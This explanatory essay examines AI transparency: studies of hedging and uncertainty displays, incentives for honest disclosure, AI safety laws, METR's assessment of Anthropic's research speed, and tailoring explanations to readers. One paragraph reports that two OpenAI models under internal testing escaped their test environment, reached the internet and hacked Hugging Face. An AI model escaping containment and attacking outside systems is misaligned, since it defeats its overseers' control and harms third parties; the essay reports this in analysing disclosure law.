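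Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All of them could search the web. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. Of these three groups, one saw no hedges, another saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") on half of the answers, and the third saw impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") on half.

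| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, nearly to the level of people who had no AI. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of words matters. The hedges did differ in how much people wanted to use the system afterwards, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

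The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong. The benefit came from making people more cautious about a system that was wrong half the time. With a more accurate system, the same hedges could do harm. This can be estimated by comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group:

| | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
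|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 92.2% without a hedge, 89.2% with one | 94.8% without, 83.1% with |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 43.6% without a hedge, 52.0% with one | 32.8% without, 48.0% with |

A first-person hedge cost people 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained them 8.4 points when it was wrong. The loss and gain balance at a certain level of AI accuracy:

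break-even accuracy = gain when the AI is wrong ÷ (gain when it is wrong + loss when it is right)

The break-even accuracy is about 74% for first-person hedges and 57% for impersonal ones. If the effects stayed the same, adding hedges at random to a system more accurate than this would lead people to give more wrong answers. The underlying differences are rough and come from an exploratory analysis, so the break-even points are only illustrative. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should do much better.

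Microsoft cites this experiment when advising designers on first-person hedging. The company warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a product's actual users. One of its suggested phrases is "I am 60% confident that…", which Kim and colleagues did not test.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) examines hedges that do carry information. It compares a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. People's confidence was generally less accurate, a difference the researchers call the calibration gap. They then analyzed their experimental results using a rule that matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence. Under this rule, the gap narrowed for all three models tested, and people's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Some of the gap remained, so people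 did not make full use of the information in the models' confidence.

### Hedges in other languages

Speakers of different languages also hedge to different degrees. Japanese speakers commonly use phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" even for ordinary statements, while German and Mandarin speakers tend to use stronger expressions. Rathi and colleagues tested how these differences affect reliance on AI, with 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

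The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording on exam questions. They multiplied the two rates to estimate the chance that a person would rely on a wrong answer when the wording was strong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
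| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The estimate for Japanese is nearly 1.6 times that for English, but it applies only to strongly worded answers, and 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence in Japanese were weak. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the frequent hedging does not necessarily make Japanese speakers safer.

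The two rates come from different questions, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference in how people read hedges. A company that translates its chatbot's hedges from English can't assume they will have the same effect. Leaving them out also affects reliance, since people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, as Rathi and colleagues note.

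### Highlighting doubtful words and steps

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among many sound ones, which a single confidence score can't show. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, whose answers were wrong half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of these displays:

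- a bar showing uncertainty about the whole answer
- a diagram of the claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty
- red highlighting on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, with a rise of about 6 points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%. Highlighting improbable words also gave little benefit in the earlier experiment with programmers. People may have assumed that words without highlighting were safe to trust, though this explanation was not tested.

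The diagram reduced checking but did not change agreement. People who saw it opened a link on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web less often and felt less sure of their own answers. The diagram apparently made people more doubtful while giving them the impression that they had already examined the evidence.

Each display had its own design and its own method of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. The AI's confidence was also often too high when it was wrong. Highlighting based on a more accurate estimate of whether each claim is true might work better, as highlighting likely edits did for programmers.

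### The costs of a warning

Warnings slow people down. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people shown impersonal hedges spent 2.23 minutes on questions where the AI's answer was hedged and 1.84 minutes on the others, a difference of about 23 seconds.

People also ignore warnings. They still accepted 48% of wrong answers that carried a first-person hedge. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is even easier to ignore because it is the same for every answer, like system A's 70%, so it can't help anyone choose which answers to check.

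Heeding a warning has its own cost when the answer was right. Impersonal hedges lowered people's accuracy on the AI's right answers from 94.8% to 83.1%. People who check before rejecting an answer can avoid this loss, provided they have a reliable source. The rule for when an explanation is worth checking also applies here, with the confidence in each answer replacing the AI's overall accuracy. If checking always reveals the truth, it is worthwhile when:

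confidence < 1 − (cost of checking ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour. The user should check any answer with confidence below about 83%. With system A, the user checks all 100 answers, which takes 1,000 minutes and catches 30 errors, for a net saving of 800 minutes. With system B, the user checks only the 50 doubtful answers, which takes 500 minutes and catches 25 errors, for a net saving of 1,000 minutes.

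The threshold for checking an answer depends on the user. Someone who would lose only 15 minutes to an error should check answers with less than 33% confidence, and none of B's answers fall that low. Well-calibrated numbers let both users apply their own thresholds, whereas a developer who attaches the same hedge to every answer below 83% sets one threshold for everyone.

If a system withholds its doubtful answers, users can't decide for themselves whether to use them. If B gave only its 50 confident answers, 90% of them would be right, but users would lose 25 right answers along with 25 wrong ones. That may be a good trade for drug doses, where a pharmacist can supply the answer and a mistake could be fatal, but it is a poor one for someone who wants ideas about why their car won't start and can test each suggestion in a minute.

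## Why a disclosure should be believed, and what disclosure cannot do

Most information about an AI system comes from the company that sells it. That company usually writes the documentation and chooses which test results to publish and what to leave out. If it tells a benefits office that its model rarely makes mistakes on disability claims, the office may have no way to check this before buying. The office then has to judge how likely the company would be to say so if it were false.

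Bayes' rule turns that question into a calculation:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if it is true ÷ chance of the claim if it is false)

Suppose the office at first thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, and the company would certainly make the claim if it were true. If the company would also make it 90% of the time when it was false, the office should now think it about 53% likely to be true. If the company would make it only 5% of the time when it was false, the office should think it about 95% likely to be true.

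### What makes a false claim less likely

A penalty deters a false claim if:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from the claim

If a false claim would win a £2 million contract and the company has a one in ten chance of being caught, being caught has to cost it more than £20 million to deter the claim. That cost includes lost customers as well as fines. A buyer can also write a penalty into the contract, for instance by making the supplier pay for each wrong refusal.

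Penalties for false statements do less to prevent omissions. A company that runs ten tests and publishes only the seven best results may not have said anything false. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records could notice the other three, but an evaluator that depends on the company for fees or future invitations has a reason to be lenient.

If a developer publishes a test's questions, settings and scoring rule, any customer or rival can check the score by running the test again, though most published scores lack some of those details. Outsiders can't use this method to check claims about what a company trained its model on or how its staff use an unreleased model.

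A company's record of accurate statements gives some reason to believe a new one if the earlier claims were checkable and as tempting to falsify. Even if 20 claims all held up, the rate of false claims could still be as high as about 15%, by the same rule of thumb used for tests without failures. Honesty about benchmark scores is weak evidence that a company will be honest when doing so would delay a profitable release.

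### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. As passed, it covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. The reports cover the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

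Other information goes only to the state. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but it protects employees who report dangers.

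New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

Illinois went further on verification. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large AI companies to develop frameworks for reducing risk and to undergo yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago reported in *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The legislature passed the act in May and Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Illinois laws passed in May normally take effect the following January unless they set another date, so companies have probably not completed an audit under it yet. An audit may also show only that a company follows its own framework, not that the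 framework is adequate.

The European Union's AI Act is broader, because its documentation duties apply to general-purpose models whether or not they pose a catastrophic risk. Developers must:

- publish a summary of the content they used for training
- give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limits
- keep technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request

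Many open models are exempt from the second and third duties in the list. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2026, it can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

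These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. Claude Sonnet 4, which GOV.UK Chat used in its trials, came out in May 2025, so the later deadline applies to it. Even a complete summary might not show whether a developer trained a model on pirated books, because it describes the main sources of data and need not list every work.

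A benefits office would get more from the European duties than the American ones, because the three state laws mainly concern disasters. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could comply fully without publishing anything about wrongly refused claims.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

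*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims.

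California has so far built more of the first half than the second. Ziosi and the other contributors recommend that the state strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report's footnotes disclose these moves, so readers can take them into account.

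In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose this, but the company did so voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Where the law does not require disclosure, the public depends on companies to volunteer bad news.

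### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A dispute about how fast Anthropic's research is moving shows what outside access can add. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches this threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling.

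METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

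Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR had also read the private version of the August risk report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

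The public wording was compatible with the private estimate but understated how close Anthropic was to its threshold, and only someone who had seen both versions could know that. SB 53's rule against misleading statements might not help, because it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and Anthropic could point to its belief that the estimate was too high.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) also accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing response as a negative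 answer. METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. These are only two reports, but they suggest that readers should examine how Anthropic supports a risk rating even when the rating seems right.

### What an outside reader can conclude

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended on what was removed. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

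Readers therefore have much better evidence for some of the findings than for others.

| METR's finding | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising faster | An estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions | That the internal scores are accurate |
| Overall progress has roughly doubled | The same benchmark analysis | How METR weighed the redacted evidence |
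| AI causes most of the acceleration | Very little | Nearly all of METR's reasons |
| The August report understated the acceleration | Quotations and a calculation from the private version | That METR chose representative passages |

A reader could conclude from the benchmark evidence alone that progress has probably sped up, but not that its pace has doubled. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell to a factor of 1.4. Anyone who accepts a figure near 2 is relying partly on METR's judgement.

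That judgement deserves weight because METR is funded by donations and published facts that were awkward for itself and for Anthropic. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It is also unclear which finding Anthropic would have preferred, so a reader can't treat this one as a reluctant admission. Crossing the threshold invites calls for restraint, but fast progress may attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

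METR was free to share its main conclusions, but the redactions hid most of the reasoning behind them, so an outsider who suspects a mistake has nowhere to look for it.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. After reading the public version, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. She also estimated how much AI must be speeding up the company's researchers. Computing power for training was not growing faster, so the whole acceleration had to come from better methods, which would need to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Her simple model gives researchers' labour and computing power for experiments equal importance:

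rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power unchanged, a two- to threefold increase in the rate requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. This fits the staff's estimate, in informal polls, that AI made them about 12 times faster, though METR considered those polls very loose evidence. The result depends heavily on giving labour and computing power equal weight, and the redacted details about bottlenecks are the sort of evidence that could have tested this assumption.

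Cotra notes that, in the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This statement is weaker than her conclusion, but it makes a figure near 2 more believable, especially since securities law penalises false statements to investors. It does not independently confirm the figure, because Anthropic and METR drew on much of the same internal data.

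### When withholding is reasonable

Some information is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help someone get the model's advice on making a weapon. Publishing test questions lets developers train on them, which spoils the test. Training data can contain personal details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons to give evaluators deep access to information that the company will not publish.

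Commercial and safety reasons for withholding information can be hard to separate. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's assessment removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information helps Anthropic keep its lead, and also protects the public if a faster AI race is dangerous.

Legitimate reasons for secrecy make silence harder to interpret. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if sellers can prove their product's quality at no cost, buyers should assume the worst of any seller who stays quiet. Sellers of above-average products disclose first, which lowers the average among those still silent. The best of the remaining sellers then disclose too, and this continues until only sellers of the worst products have nothing to gain by disclosing. But buyers can't safely assume the worst when a good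 seller might also have a reason to stay quiet. If a developer leaves a safety test out of its report, a buyer can't tell whether the model failed the test or the details would help an attacker.

Redaction rules can reduce this ambiguity. Under SB 53, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. METR's agreement with Anthropic went further by letting readers learn whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions.

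Before the assessment came out, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should have to trust evaluators to be honest, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. When the evidence is public, other companies can copy safety methods that work, scientists with different incentives can contribute, and everyone can see which evaluators do good work. The assessment of Anthropic fell well short of this, though an earlier METR exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came closer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to the evaluators' conclusions. That exercise concerned the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, and information about this may be less useful to a competitor than knowing how to speed up research.

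Another option is to let people with legal powers see what the public can't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Legislators could then question Anthropic about the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors, provided Congress kept it confidential and had experts to interpret it.

### Whether seeing leads to knowing

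In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the common assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can then hold those responsible to account. Among other limits, they note that a company can bury the important facts in a mass of disclosure, and that publicity may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. They recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions around the software, as well as inside it. For example, someone who could inspect every number in Claude would still not know whether the guidance behind a GOV.UK Chat answer was out of date, or who would compensate a parent who lost money by following that answer.

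This is a strong argument that disclosure is not enough, but a weaker one against disclosure itself. METR found the problem with the August report because it could see the private version and had the expertise to interpret it. A platform that reads OpenAI's card for its abuse-image classifier can change the classifier's threshold. Ananny and Crawford's point about power still applies to the METR case, because readers who learned that Anthropic's research had sped up gained no way to slow it down.

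The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to the goal of increasing trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, she argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that openness can add to confusion by flooding people with information they can't assess. In her view, institutions should aim to be trustworthy and to give people usable evidence that they are. In a 2013 talk she gave the example of a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. This policy makes the shop vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a reason to trust it even if they can't judge the quality of the socks.

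A company's promise to correct any mistake users report may cost it very little, because people who get a wrong answer from an AI system often never find out. A refund on socks works because customers can tell when they don't fit. A benefits office could offer better evidence by having staff recheck a random sample of refusals. If they rechecked 200 of 10,000 refusals and found 10 mistakes, about 500 claimants had probably been wrongly refused, with a plausible range of roughly 200 to 800. The office could publish that estimate and reopen similar cases without waiting for anyone to complain.

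O'Neill's standard also leaves a practical difficulty, because a claimant may be unable to use evidence that an expert can. Most people will have to rely on someone else's reading of the evidence, and will need grounds for trusting that person. Cotra's proposal helps, since other experts who can see the same evidence can expose a careless evaluator.

### Information without control

Disclosure can also shift responsibility onto the people least able to bear it. Once a company has warned that its chatbot makes mistakes, it may blame the user who failed to check. A system card takes about two hours to read, so someone who used five AI products and read a new card for each of them four times a year would spend about 40 hours a year reading. Afterward, they could stop using a product but could not change it.

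Defenders of disclosure can reply that it protects even people who don't read it, but this is true only if some of those who do read it can force a change. Most people who eat in restaurants never see an inspector's full report, but they benefit if the inspector can close a dirty kitchen. Regulators, journalists and large buyers could do similar work for AI users, though publication alone doesn't give them the power to force a change. California's legislators acknowledged part of this in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that collective safety would also depend on developers "taking due care".

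The objection is most serious for people who did not choose the system. A claimant can't switch to another benefits office because they dislike its software. If the office tells them that an AI system recommended refusal because of their savings, the value of that information depends on what they can do next. In Britain a claimant can usually ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal, which could overturn the decision if the savings figure was wrong. Without a right of appeal, knowing the reason for the refusal would not help them get the money.

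## When fitting information to the reader's goal matters

A claimant who wants to appeal against a refused benefit needs to know which figure in the claim led to the refusal. The caseworker needs to know whether to accept the AI system's recommendation on that claim, and the manager who bought the system needs its error rate over thousands of claims. The office could put all of this in one document for everyone to search, or it could write a version for each of them. Tailoring means choosing the content or form of information to fit a stakeholder's goal. Extra versions take money and staff time to write and keep accurate, so they are worth producing only if they improve people's decisions enough.

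### Four ways to tailor

Designers often don't know a reader's goal, so they go by something easier to observe. They can tailor information by:

- role, with one version for caseworkers and another for claimants
- goal, with one version for people deciding whether to accept a recommendation and another for people who want to challenge it
- expertise, with a technical version and a plain one
- individual preference, with each person getting the format they like best, such as a chart or a paragraph

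Tailoring an explanation to a reader's role, expertise, preferences or goal can produce conflicting results. Suppose the claimant is a retired statistician who likes charts. Tailoring by role would produce a short, simple letter, tailoring by expertise would produce a technical report, and tailoring by preference would produce a chart. Any of these could leave out the savings figure that decided the claim. Only tailoring by goal starts from what the claimant needs for an appeal.

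### Different goals in the same job

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier work for sorting readers by job or level of expertise. A category such as "model consumers" covers both doctors and patients, who know very different amounts about medicine. A scale from novice to expert leaves out what people learn from experience, such as a patient's knowledge of their own illness.

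They therefore describe what people know separately from what they want. Knowledge can be formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience). It can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the social setting in which people use the system. People have two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, which underlie seven more immediate objectives. The invented questions in this table show how one caseworker could have all seven.

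| Objective | A caseworker's question |
|---|---|
| Improve the model | Which kinds of claim does it keep getting wrong, and where do I report them? |
| Comply with rules | Does it use any information that the law forbids us to consider? |
| Act on an output | How likely is this recommendation to be right? |
| Justify an action | What reason can I give the claimant? |
| Understand how data are used | Does the system store my notes? |
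| Learn about the subject | Which mistakes on the form most often lead to a refusal? |
| Contest a decision | What evidence would persuade my manager to overrule the system? |

Whoever wrote a single "caseworker version" would have to answer all of these questions or guess which one mattered that day. *Gamut*, a study built around a tool for exploring models, found that professional data scientists also differed in their reasons for interpreting a model. They adjusted their explanations to their audience, often making them simpler but less complete.

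People in different jobs can share an objective too. Developers want to find a model's errors, and so may activists who suspect that it treats some people unfairly. The same information can also serve several objectives. Evidence that a recommendation is unreliable helps a caseworker decide whether to follow it and helps a claimant contest it.

Suresh and colleagues checked their framework against 58 papers and found that it could describe the readers and needs in all of them. This makes it a good vocabulary for planning, but does not show that people make better decisions when designers use it.

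### The argument for tailoring

The case for writing separate versions depends on four premises:

1. Readers face different decisions.
2. Those decisions need different information.
3. The designer can find out which decision a reader faces.
4. The fitted version improves the decision by more than it costs.

If any of them fails, one well-written version for everyone is the better choice.

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) bases its advice to AI companies on the fact that readers face different decisions. Investors decide where to put their money, governments decide what rules to make and enforce, and campaigners decide which harms to oppose. Allison-Hope and Wallace doubt that one report could satisfy them all, partly because some readers care about a model, some about a whole system and some about the company. Wallace works for Partnership on AI,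 and Allison-Hope consults for it. The organization has drafted recommendations on what companies should disclose, so both have an interest in companies taking this advice.

Different decisions often need different information. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) draws on research into how people explain things to each other. They rarely list every cause, and instead pick out those that are relevant, unusual or open to change. Suppose a model's recommendation on a claim depends on savings, working hours and postcode. The caseworker may want the most relevant factor, savings. An engineer looking for faults would want the unusual one, postcode, and a claimant planning a new application would want the one they can change, working hours. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that how well a form of AI support works depends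 on the task.

Other facts matter to nearly every reader. OpenAI's abuse-image classifier detects far fewer of the images tagged as showing Black children. A platform, a developer and a regulator would use that fact differently, but all three need the same figures.

### Whether designers know what readers need

Experts can be poor judges of what will help someone else. In *What is Interpretable?* (2018), 14 doctors used a decision-support system and rated their confidence in it after seeing various kinds of evidence. Thirty computer scientists predicted an average doctor's ratings, but their predictions differed from the doctors' own. Additional evidence also did not always raise the doctors' confidence. The group of doctors was small, and higher confidence isn't always desirable, but the result is a good reason to ask readers what would help them before designing for them.

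Designers may also supply what is easy to explain. *Trust in Data Science* (2020) describes a company project in which data scientists found it difficult, and often impossible, to explain why a model had made a particular decision. They instead explained how the algorithm worked in general, which few of their business colleagues found useful.

The obvious way to fit information to readers' goals is to ask them what they need. *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2022) used scenarios of how people would work with code-writing tools to study what needs explaining in them. Research like this can uncover questions that a designer would have missed. To learn whether answering those questions leads to better code, researchers would have to compare the code people write with and without the answers.

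Reuel and colleagues, whose Evaluation Cards database gathers published test results, interviewed people who use such results in their work. They held 12 interviews between February and April 2026, though the paper says ten in places. Nearly all the technical evaluators asked whether they could repeat a test. Every policy participant wanted to know whether the developer or an outsider had reported a score. Both groups worried about comparing scores from different sources. The policy participants also stressed that people in policy jobs have little time and need clear conclusions.

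Job titles were an unreliable guide even in this small group. Three of the interviewees did both technical and policy work, including two who ran evaluations at a government agency. Allison-Hope and Wallace write that benchmark results are unlikely to mean much to policymakers, but that would not hold for these three. However, Reuel and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own contacts, so the group probably knew more about testing than most policymakers do.

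When a designer can't predict a reader's goal, the reader may be able to supply it. Liao and Vaughan suggest interactive documentation that lets people try the model on their own examples. A benefits office could then test the model on claims like the ones it handles, if its staff knew which were worth testing.

### Tools made for one profession

People may ask for information that doesn't help them, so the most useful experiments measure decisions. Liao and Vaughan's warning about tools that make data scientists overconfident comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). These tools target data scientists and machine-learning practitioners, so the study tests how much tailoring to a profession can help.

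The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems they faced at work. They then planted such problems in a dataset of American incomes from 1994 and trained models on it. Eleven other data scientists examined a model with one of two popular tools, which chart how each input affects the predictions. The researchers gave each of them a printed tutorial and asked questions that pointed towards the planted problems.

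| Problem | Data scientists who identified it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may no longer describe current incomes | 10 |
| A handful of wrong predictions gives little idea of how to improve the model | 8 |
| The average age, 38, had replaced the real ages of some high earners | 4 |
| Two columns recorded the same facts about education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
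| One type of employer appeared under several names | 1 |

The replaced ages made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38. This jump could be seen in the charts, but only four people found its cause. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. They report that participants leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious, and even when the explanations were deliberately nonsensical, though more experienced people did this less.

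The study shows that information designed for the right profession can still fail to serve its readers' purpose. It can't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding faults, because no group worked without a tool.

### Selecting what to show

Lai and colleagues had better results with a simpler task. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative, helped by an AI that highlighted the words behind its answer. In the first experiment, 118 participants worked through a small sample of reviews, either choosing the words they considered relevant or correcting the AI's choices. Software then predicted which words each person would find relevant in new reviews and prioritized them in the highlighting.

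Compared with the full highlighting, the selected version improved decisions and reduced overreliance when the AI was wrong. Some of the benefits came from letting people give their own input, which also made the task more work. A second experiment, with 161 people, replaced that input with choices from a panel of similar people.

The second experiment's explanations fitted what people like the participants generally considered relevant, so a developer could show the same selection to everyone. The results are therefore stronger evidence for leaving out distracting words than for making a separate version for each reader.

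### Preferred formats and better decisions

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) directly compared explanations tailored to the individual with explanations in a uniform format. Participants guided a simulated self-driving car through a city full of roadblocks. At each junction, an AI suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a coloured map of the scene or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The explanations for these contained a feature that participants had learned to look for, such as a mention of the weather.

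In a first study of 30 people, sentences were the most popular format and led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than maps did. But individual preferences did not reliably predict which format worked best for each person. For example, people who liked maps best did not do best with maps.

The researchers then built a system that balanced what a person liked against what had helped that person avoid mistakes:

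chance of showing a format = w × preference score + (1 − w) × performance score

The two scores are probabilities that reflect the person's feedback and past mistakes, and the weight w is high when the system predicts that the person will choose correctly. Suppose a person's preference score for decision trees is 0.7 and their performance score is 0.2. If the system predicts a 90% chance that they will take the right turn, w is 0.9 and the chance of showing a tree is 65%. If it predicts a 90% chance that they will take a wrong turn, w is 0.1 and the chance of showing a tree falls to 25%.

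In a second study, 60 people each used this system and one of four alternatives. They accepted more wrong suggestions when the format followed only their preferences or was random. Balanced tailoring did not differ significantly from choosing formats only by performance or from giving everyone sentences.

For a designer, the most important comparison is with sentences, the best single format. Tailoring had no detectable advantage over them, although it looked worthwhile against a random format. If the four groups were equal in size, each comparison involved only about 15 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Silva and colleagues reasonably suggest using balanced tailoring where nobody knows the best format yet. Unlike real systems, however, theirs always had access to the correct turn, so it could detect when a person was about to make a mistake.

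*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment on loan applications in which people's ratings of explanations also differed from the explanations' effects. The 288 participants found counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have altered the output, less understandable than other kinds. Yet these explanations reduced mental effort and increased reliance on the AI, particularly when it was right.

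Changing the style of an explanation can also alter behaviour without improving it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the style affected how often people followed an AI's predictions but had no significant effect on people's accuracy. The experiment did not tailor the style to individuals, but it suggests that the number of people who act on a tailored explanation may not show whether it improves their decisions.

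### Tailoring that persuades

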